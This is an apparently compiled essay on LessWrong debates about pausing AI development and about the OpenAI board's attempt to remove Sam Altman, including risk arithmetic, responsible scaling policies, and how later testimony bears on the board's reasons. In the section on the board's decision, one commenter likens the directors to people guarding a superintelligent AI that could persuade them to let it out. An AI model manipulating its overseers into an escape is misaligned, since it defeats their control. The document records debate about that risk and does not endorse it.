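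Quintin Pope, who had written a reply to Yudkowsky of about 12,000 words, put the risk at around 5 percent. Another critic argued that a neural network trained on another network's outputs becomes an approximate copy of it. Language models train on human writing, so the critic thought they might turn out roughly as well-meaning as the people they copy.

Users also disagreed about how well such copies hold up in unfamiliar situations. One optimist argued that the game-playing program AlphaZero learned concepts people could recognise, which suggested that sensible concepts survive as systems become more capable. The optimist withdrew the argument after other users pointed to research in which odd strategies beat Go programs stronger than any human.

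Some users thought the exact probability hardly mattered. The critic who expected well-meaning copies put the risk near 5 percent and thought a 50 percent risk would call for much the same policy. That view is reasonable for a moratorium, but less so for the use of force. Suppose an air strike has a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. The expected loss is 5 percent of everyone alive, so the strike must lower the risk of extinction by more than 5 percentage points to save lives on balance. If the risk is only 5 percent to begin with, even a strike that eliminated it would save no lives on balance.

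Users discussed this trade in response to a tweet Yudkowsky had deleted. Someone had asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, and he had answered that enough should survive to form a viable population with a sustainable food supply. He deleted the answer because he feared people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike. A commenter under Ngo's post agreed that he had not advocated one, but found his certainty about AGI "a bit scandalous" as grounds for preferring nuclear devastation. Another replied that the choice was between two risks and required certainty about neither.

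The reply is right, but a war would not necessarily remove the danger from AI. One user warned that survivors of a nuclear war over alignment would hate the word "alignment" and probably find it harder to cooperate than before.

### What would a 30-year halt cost?

A halt has drawbacks even without the use of force. One commenter argued that people who care mostly about those now alive, and who think only advanced AI can cure ageing, would see a 30-year ban as mass manslaughter. The commenter estimated that ageing would kill 1.9 to 3.8 billion people over that period.

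About 8 billion people were alive in 2023. If only they count, a halt breaks even when the reduction in extinction risk, multiplied by 8 billion, equals the number of deaths from the delay. At the lower figure of 1.9 billion deaths, the halt must reduce the risk by 1.9 ÷ 8, or about 24 percentage points. At the higher figure of 3.8 billion, the required reduction is about 48 points.

The calculation assumes that without a halt AI would arrive and cure ageing immediately, that nothing else would cure it within 30 years, and that the halt would cause no other deaths. It also counts every death equally, whatever the person's age. If AI took ten years to produce a cure, roughly a third of these deaths would happen anyway. The higher figure looks too high because it implies about 127 million deaths a year, twice as many as now occur from all causes.

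Counting future people changes the result, because extinction would prevent them from living and a delay would not. If 72 billion future people are included, 80 billion lives are at stake, and the halt needs to reduce the risk by only 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points. With 792 billion future people, it needs to reduce the risk by less than half a percentage point. The commenter's opponent gave future lives the same weight as present ones. The commenter replied that nobody can consistently act on that view, because tiny chances of enormous stakes would then override everything else.

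The same arithmetic applies to a risk of about 1 percent, the estimate of a user who thought Yudkowsky's proposals "deranged" at that level. Someone replied that 1 percent of 8 billion is 80 million people, enough to justify several decades of safety research. This supports a halt that long only if future people also count, because 80 million is little more than the lower estimate of how many people would die in one year of delay.

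Users said even less about how far a halt would reduce the risk. The commenter who supplied the death figures argued that it would help only if alignment was neither easy nor impossible. If alignment was easy, people would die during an unnecessary delay, and if it was impossible, the delay would only postpone extinction. The commenter also doubted that much could be learned during a halt, because engineers learn from failures and nobody would be building the systems that fail. The opponent replied that governments also needed time to work out regulation, and that if safe AI was impossible, never building it would save everyone. The last point favours Yudkowsky's indefinite moratorium over a fixed 30-year one. Neither user estimated the reduction in risk, although the break-even calculation depends on it.

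Progress against ageing would reduce the losses from delaying AI, as a commenter on the extinction statement also argued. The user who estimated a 1 percent risk offered to accept restrictions on AI in return for far more spending on life extension. That user was told that practically everyone in alignment already wanted this. In *Architects of Our Own Demise*, Roko (2023) later suggested using AI against ageing, which Yudkowsky's possible exemption for biology would have allowed.

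### Did the bluntness help?

According to one user, a TIME staff writer said that the magazine had approached Yudkowsky for the essay. Within days of its publication, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked at a White House press briefing about the claim that everyone on Earth would die. "It sounds crazy, but is it?" he said. Mowshowitz compared the official response to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians dismiss an approaching comet, but he took Doocy's question as evidence that boldness can work.

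There was evidence of harm too. One user reported that the prevailing view inside a leading AGI lab was that Yudkowsky "came off as an unhinged lunatic". The opinion of lab staff mattered because labs were among the organisations that would have to stop. Another user said Yudkowsky was a better thinker than most people but also "obnoxious, arrogant, and most importantly, disliked", and wanted someone else as the public face of AI safety. Someone replied by asking who else was going to write the article.

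Users also disagreed about how ready the public was to believe in an AI apocalypse. One thought the average person was even less ready than the technology crowd. When someone said that polls showed the opposite, the user admitted to relying on a few conversations with relatives. Mowshowitz cited a poll in which 46 percent of Americans, and 60 percent of adults under 30, were somewhat or very concerned that AI could end human life on Earth. The poll suggests that Yudkowsky's main claim was less strange to the public than many users assumed. It does not show that people wanted air strikes or that the essay had changed anyone's mind.

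Mowshowitz would have kept the essay's treaty proposal and left out its two most quoted sentences. Another user suspected that readers would then have dismissed the treaty as unenforceable. Some of the mockery came from the forum itself, where Barnett (2023) parodied the essay on April Fools' Day in *Shutting down AI is not enough. We need to destroy all technology*. The parody had 146 points as of November 2025.

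### Responsible scaling policies

By October 2023, LessWrong users were debating a more limited halt. Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer commits to stop scaling if a model develops specified dangerous capabilities before specified safeguards are in place. Unlike the pause letter, such a policy specifies what would start a pause and what would end it. It also requires no treaty. But the developer chooses the conditions and can change them unless a government adopts them too.

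Anthropic had published such a policy in September, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher there, defended the idea on 14 October in "RSPs are pauses done right". Simeon Campos answered on 25 October with "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". Christiano's post of 24 October discussed the policies together with regulation, and he also held that a good enough pause would solve the problem. On 14 September 2026, Christiano's post had 220 points on LessWrong, Hubinger's had 162 and Campos's had 123.

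One user thought that Christiano's point about a pause should "be shouted from the rooftops". Another agreed with the point but opposed publicizing it so loudly. They compared this to making climate scientists endorse the end of capitalism, which might stop climate change in theory but would not help anyone campaigning against climate change. A third replied that people can call a pause the ideal solution and still recommend something more achievable. This user wanted every responsible scaling policy to include a statement that a pause would be ideal, because a halt becomes less likely if influential people do not know that experts would prefer one.

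Another commenter separated two reasons for not supporting a pause. Someone may expect governments to carry it out badly, or may think it an excellent policy that will never happen. Campaigners objected only to people keeping quiet for the second reason. They had a point, since that silence makes a pause look less popular than it is.

### MIRI's turn to policy

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive wrote that policy work offered "a glimmer of hope", and by the end of that year the institute was hiring people to communicate its message to the public. A user who assessed the TIME essay for LessWrong's yearly review asked, "How could I have thought that faster?" and called the essay an important milestone in this change.

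This review prompted the exchange in which Yudkowsky denied having become an optimist about policy. The reviewer replied that the review was about MIRI's strategy, not his exact views. Yudkowsky had lost hope in alignment by April 2022, so MIRI could have changed its strategy a year before the essay. But few people might have listened. One commenter believed that no major outlet would have published such a warning before ChatGPT.

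### The argument in 2026

In February 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom posted a paper on when to develop superintelligence, considering the interests of people already alive. He listed ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. If either came too early, people might dismiss later calls for a pause. Work might move to military programmes or to less scrupulous countries. Governments might build an oppressive apparatus to enforce a pause, or a temporary pause might become permanent. Computing power and better algorithms might accumulate during a pause and cause a dangerous leap when it ended.

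One critic replied that most of the items on Bostrom's list described failed pauses. The critic argued that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would end only when there was a consensus on safety or on taking the risk. The critic added that controlling large data centres was no harder than controlling nuclear material, which had not led to global totalitarianism. The critic conceded that a pause in 2023 might have come too early, but thought a pause in 2026 was unlikely to. These arguments support a well-designed pause, but campaigners cannot choose the pause they will get, so Bostrom's list still matters to anyone deciding whether to campaign.

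Bostrom's post had only 48 points on LessWrong in September 2026, but 89 comments. PauseAI is a group that lobbies for an international treaty. A post in June presenting it as the social movement AI safety needed had 170 points, while a post about the group's protest in October 2023 had 37. Other posts that summer were about whether anyone could enforce a pause and how many companies would have to stop. One, headed "OpenAI has already ended an internal pause", had 109 points. A post arguing that a global pause almost certainly would not happen had 32 points and one comment.

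On 3 September 2026 a LessWrong user posted the news that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Within eleven days the post had 225 points and 31 comments. Only the TIME essay had a higher score among the posts that LessWrong listed under AI pauses.

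## What did users conclude from the failed removal of Sam Altman?

The pause letter and the TIME essay called for outside limits on AI companies, but OpenAI's directors already had the formal power to limit the company themselves. In November they dismissed Altman, but within days three of the four directors who had voted against him were losing their seats. LessWrong users argued about whether the directors had been right to try to remove him and why they had failed.

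### OpenAI's board and the five days

In 2023 a non-profit controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. Its directors had a duty to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and OpenAI warned investors that they might never make any money. Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, pointed out that nobody had authority over the directors, so a majority at a single meeting could take full control. But their only real powers were to choose the chief executive and each other. A chief executive who knows this can make it very damaging to dismiss him.

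The board had six members that November. Three worked for OpenAI and were Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever also co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems smarter than people. The three outside members were Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

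- **17 November:** Sutskever and the three outside directors dismiss Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also remove Brockman as chairman. Brockman and three senior researchers resign, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive.
- **18 and 19 November:** Altman negotiates a return. The talks fail, and the board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.
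- **20 November:** Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offers Altman and Brockman a new AI lab. In a letter first signed by 505 of about 700 employees, staff threaten to follow them unless the board resigns. Sutskever signs too. *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, a newsletter article, soon put the count at about 700 of 770.
- **22 November:** OpenAI announces an agreement in principle for Altman's return. The new board consists of Bret Taylor, a former co-head of Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo.

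### First guesses

Chan (2023) shared the announcement on LessWrong the same day, in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*. The board had given almost no reasons, so users tried to infer them from the directors' beliefs. Toner worked on AI safety, and McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, an effective altruist charity. D'Angelo's views were less clear. He had signed the extinction statement, but he had also praised an article on the unintended consequences of pausing AI research. His signature did little to explain the firing, because Altman had signed as well.

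Some commenters in Chan's thread were pleased. One argued that people who speed up AI should lose their labs soon after, so that only those with unselfish reasons would do it. Another called firing Altman "a one time use card" and said it made sense only if OpenAI was about to build AGI. A third had wanted a single clear leader in the race, like the user who defended OpenAI's lead in March, and considered Sutskever one of the best people to run OpenAI's safety work. The manner of the firing shook that confidence, and this user wrote that safety efforts should not feel like a "last minute emergency".

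In his first summary, "OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend", Mowshowitz wrote that the board had botched the removal. He also rejected the popular account of a simple fight between safety and speed. At that point, users had good evidence that the board had botched the removal, but very little against the popular account.

### gwern's reconstruction

On 22 November gwern, a pseudonymous essayist and long-standing user, offered an explanation based on the board's votes. The New York Times had just reported that Altman reprimanded Toner for a paper she co-wrote in October. The paper compared how AI companies signal their commitment to safety and was more favourable to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Altman wrote to colleagues that criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight", and senior staff discussed whether to remove her.

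In gwern's account, the board had split evenly, with Altman, Brockman and (Altman believed) Sutskever on one side and the three outside directors on the other. Neither side could appoint anyone new. If Toner left, Altman would have three votes against two and could fill the empty seats with allies. But Sutskever had changed sides, which briefly gave the outside directors the fourth vote they needed to dismiss Altman, and the four did so before he could win Sutskever back.

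A reader asked why the board had hurried to remove Altman, since a three-to-three vote would presumably not have removed Toner. gwern replied that Altman would never have let it come to a vote, because that would have turned a disagreement among colleagues into open conflict. In gwern's view, Altman needed only to put enough pressure on Toner to make her resign. This is plausible, but gwern was inferring Altman's intentions, and no one had reported that this was his plan.

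On 25 November gwern concluded that Sutskever had turned against Altman on 15 November. gwern based this on a Wall Street Journal report that executives had discussed Toner in a chat channel Sutskever could read, and had said OpenAI needed to shed its links with effective altruism. The discussion took place about two days before the firing, and gwern thought a board meeting needed roughly that much notice. gwern also dismissed a rumour, reported by Reuters, that a project called Q* had brought OpenAI close to AGI and frightened the board.

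Mowshowitz's post of 22 November agreed that Altman's move against Toner had probably forced the board to act, and described it as part of a longer struggle for control. He added that the directors might also have worried about Altman raising tens of billions of dollars for a chip company, lobbying against strict European rules and cutting prices to grow faster. One commenter on the post objected to the claim that Altman had started the fight, since perhaps not even the participants knew who had. Another pointed out that the Times had only implied that the dispute over Toner's paper caused the crisis, and that Mowshowitz's account depended on that implication.

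### What later evidence did to gwern's account

Altman did try to have Toner removed from the board. The New Yorker reported that he had approached directors one by one, and that some felt he had misrepresented them to each other as supporting her removal. A person familiar with Altman's view said he admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate anyone. In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out.

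She also said the board was already seriously discussing his dismissal by then. She listed older grievances: the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. The commenter who distrusted the Times's implication was therefore largely right. The dispute over Toner added to an existing case against Altman, though gwern had first written that it explained everything. gwern's later comments moved toward this view as newspapers reported that senior staff had complained to the board about Altman over matters unrelated to Toner.

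Sutskever testified in 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *New Things Have Come To Light*, a post by Mowshowitz, quotes the main passages. Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year". He would not call it planning, because removal had not been feasible for most of that time. His 52-page memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other.

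This rules out 15 November as the day Sutskever turned against Altman. He had wanted Altman gone long before that, but he said a majority of the board had been friendly to Altman until some directors left. Sutskever and the three outside directors would have been four of the board's nine members at the start of 2023, but three departures made them four of six by the summer. The departures explain why the firing became possible, but not why it happened in the third week of November, so the messages about Toner may still have affected the timing.

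Another of gwern's claims fits the evidence poorly. In a widely shared comment, gwern argued that Altman had sincerely built a structure that could remove him and had changed his mind only recently, once OpenAI became a great success, which would explain why the directors trusted him for so long and then acted so abruptly. But Sutskever's doubts went back at least a year, and the New Yorker's source said that similar incidents "had been happening for years". The directors' abruptness is easier to explain if they had only recently gained a majority than if Altman had only recently changed.

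The testimony contained complaints about Altman's honesty and management, and did not support the Q* rumour that gwern had dismissed. Mowshowitz concluded that the attempted firing was mostly about "ordinary business issues" and not safety. This fits his first reading better than his second, which had described three directors who wanted a more cautious company. The two readings are partly compatible, because directors responsible for judging whether a company is safe need a chief executive who tells them the truth.

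Some of Sutskever's memo was second-hand. When the lawyers asked who had told him that Altman set Murati against another executive, he named Murati. Toner disputed his account of a merger that the board briefly considered after the firing. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said people were willing to believe extreme things about Altman, and predicted that history would find him "no more flawed than anyone". Mowshowitz thought the testimony made Achiam's view hard to accept, although he still preferred Altman to a typical replacement.

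### Duty or recklessness

Mowshowitz had presented the board's decision as a choice between firing Altman and watching him finish taking control. Several readers found this strange. One said that a manager who disagrees with an employee can usually do something between firing them on the spot and letting them do whatever they like. Others suggested that the four directors could have used their majority to fill the empty seats with sympathetic people, or could have called a meeting of all six board members and asked Altman to answer the charges before they voted.

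Users replied that Altman would have kept trying to control the board for as long as he ran the company. They also argued that the four directors had united only briefly, and that he might have persuaded one of them to change sides. One commenter compared the four to people guarding a superintelligent AI, who dare not listen to it in case it persuades them to let it out.

Sutskever's reversal three days later suggests that the majority was fragile. But this also counts against the directors' decision, because if the four could not trust themselves to stay united through one meeting with Altman, they had little reason to expect to stay united through a staff revolt.

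One user commenting on a dialogue about the firing thought the board had acted dishonourably and opposed the firing "regardless of the sign of the effect". The user suggested that an honourable board might have shown Altman five documented deceptions, given him three months' notice and let any employee see the list. Another commenter replied that warning someone who is exploiting your good faith is "pointless self-harm". This commenter also argued that, under OpenAI's unusual structure, Altman's job depended on the directors' continuing trust, so losing it was sufficient grounds to dismiss him.

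In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale completed a review for OpenAI. A comment under the EA Forum post *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* quotes its findings. The review found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. OpenAI's summary added that the decision came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

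Both camps could find support in the review, since the directors were entitled to fire Altman and did so in much the way their critics described. The review is less informative about whether they should have fired him. gwern complained that it covered only the events around the dismissal and that OpenAI published a summary instead of the full report. Mowshowitz still held in a later post, *OpenAI #12*, that Altman's conduct merited firing.

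### Why did the board say so little?

Even users who approved of the firing disliked the board's silence afterwards. Shear, the board's choice as interim chief executive, could not get a full explanation and threatened to leave if he didn't receive one. One reader of gwern's comments observed that opinion shifted in the board's favour each time a plausible account of its reasons came out.

Mowshowitz suggested that the directors might have kept quiet because they had many small examples and no single decisive one, and people who hear ten examples tend to judge the case by the weakest. Details could also have created legal trouble and made a settlement harder. Another reason emerged later, when Time reported that senior executives had brought complaints about Altman to the board, so the directors expected support from inside the company.

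That makes the original plan look less naive, but it does not excuse the silence after 20 November, when the support had clearly not come. In 2025 Mowshowitz put much of the blame on Murati and Sutskever, who had helped start the process and then would not tell employees what had upset them. He believed the removal would have worked if everyone had been open from the beginning. Nobody can test that, but an open account would probably have exposed Murati as a source while she was running the company, and most of the staff might have sided with Altman anyway.

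### Did the firing reduce existential risk?

Users were mourning the outcome, but Wentworth (2023) at first considered it a success, arguing in *Dialogue on the Claim* on 21 November that the firing had on balance reduced the risk from AGI. At the time, Altman and much of the staff seemed to be going to Microsoft, which Wentworth described as a bureaucracy where productive groups go to die. Wentworth expected what remained of OpenAI to either concentrate on safety or close. Either way, a company that was arguably leading the race would drop out, and Wentworth thought bad publicity could hardly outweigh such a large benefit.

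Wentworth's partner in the dialogue thought Altman was capable enough to get past Microsoft's bureaucracy and might even end up running the company. The partner also expected him to have more money and fewer restrictions there. OpenAI had raced hard, but it also employed people who urged restraint, and the partner thought they would have less influence at a company more focused on profit. The two agreed that they mainly disagreed about how productive the former OpenAI staff would be.

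One commenter, an engineer at Microsoft-owned GitHub, said GitHub had kept its own tools and much of its own culture, and expected that a group from OpenAI would do the same at Microsoft. Another feared that breaking up OpenAI would spread its technical knowledge, so that more groups could work at the frontier and the time OpenAI might have spent on safety would disappear. A third thought the danger depended on how far behind the next competitor was. If Meta was one or two years behind and indifferent to safety, the leaders could slow down for only that long, and a Microsoft lab in between would shorten the time further.

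In a poll on the claim, 31 people disagreed with Wentworth and three others agreed with him. One commenter pointed out that the dialogue had left out the most likely outcome, which was Altman's return. A prediction market put the chance of this at 75 percent, and he might come back with a board that cared less about safety. Thirty-six hours after the conversation, a note appeared at its end: "Well that model sure got downweighted quickly."

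Altman's return removed the basis for Wentworth's conclusion, but it did not settle the argument about Microsoft, because the staff never went there. The poll is mild evidence of good judgement on the forum, though the 31 who disagreed may have had quite different reasons.

### The reputation of effective altruism

Wentworth had also dismissed the damage to effective altruism, saying its members would notice it far more than anyone else. He compared it with the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's best-known donor. A year after that collapse, Wentworth thought the harm "just wasn't that bad". His partner answered that it was too early to know, because someone could lose a government post over the association without it becoming public, and officials who distrusted the movement's political judgement might also ignore useful alignment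 research.

One commenter said outsiders might conclude that any promise from an effective altruist came with an unspoken exception for cases where breaking it seemed better for the world. Another thought the weekend had turned thousands of technology workers against anything justified by "AI safety". On the EA Forum, in Salter (2023), *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread*, the veteran contributor Wei Dai objected that in the years before the firing, effective altruists had lent Altman money and credibility in return for a board seat, without good reason to trust him, and had avoided criticising him in public.

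The 2025 testimony undercuts the claim that the effective altruism movement organised the firing. Sutskever and Murati did most of the preparation, and neither was acting for the movement. Mowshowitz called the movement a scapegoat and thought blaming it had been a brilliant way to bury the complaints against Altman. But the story had two years to spread before the deposition, and it could damage the movement's reputation as much as if it were true. The testimony also doesn't affect Wei Dai's criticism, which concerns how the movement treated Altman before anyone tried to remove him.

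### Can a charter bind a company whose staff can leave?

Some users concluded from the five days that the board's power had never been real. Altman could take more than 90 percent of the staff with him to Microsoft, which would fund them and already had access to almost all of OpenAI's work. At that point, one commenter wrote, "the organization needs you more than you need it". A few days earlier, in a comment on Wentworth's dialogue, another user had drawn nearly the opposite lesson, saying that power lay with whoever held the legal votes and whoever controlled the computing power. Microsoft's part in the outcome supports the claim about computing power, but the directors lost even though they held the votes.

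Others blamed the choice of chief executive. One user argued that OpenAI's controls might have worked on almost anyone else, and that appointing Altman had been "inviting the fox into the henhouse". This explanation offers little reassurance to people who design charters, because controls on powerful people have to work on those who are good at resisting them.

Mowshowitz thought the board's defeat was only partial. Both sides knew the directors could still destroy the company by refusing to hand over control, and the directors used this leverage to get a new board that Altman did not obviously control. Altman and Brockman returned to the company without their board seats, while D'Angelo, who had voted for the firing, kept his. Mowshowitz hoped that a larger board with more experienced members might become a proper check. In March 2024, when the review ended, Altman rejoined the board along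 with three new directors.

Two months later Fortune reported that OpenAI had never given the Superalignment team the 20 percent of its computing power that it had publicly promised. According to the magazine's sources, OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests. By then Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the team together, had both left the company.

Users soon asked whether other companies were any safer. *Poll For Topics of Discussion and Disagreement* presented readers with the prediction that a similar fiasco would follow if Anthropic's oversight board ever seriously tried to use its powers. The responsible scaling policies that users had debated a month earlier have the same problem, because they depend on people who can enforce them when the staff and investors want to continue training.
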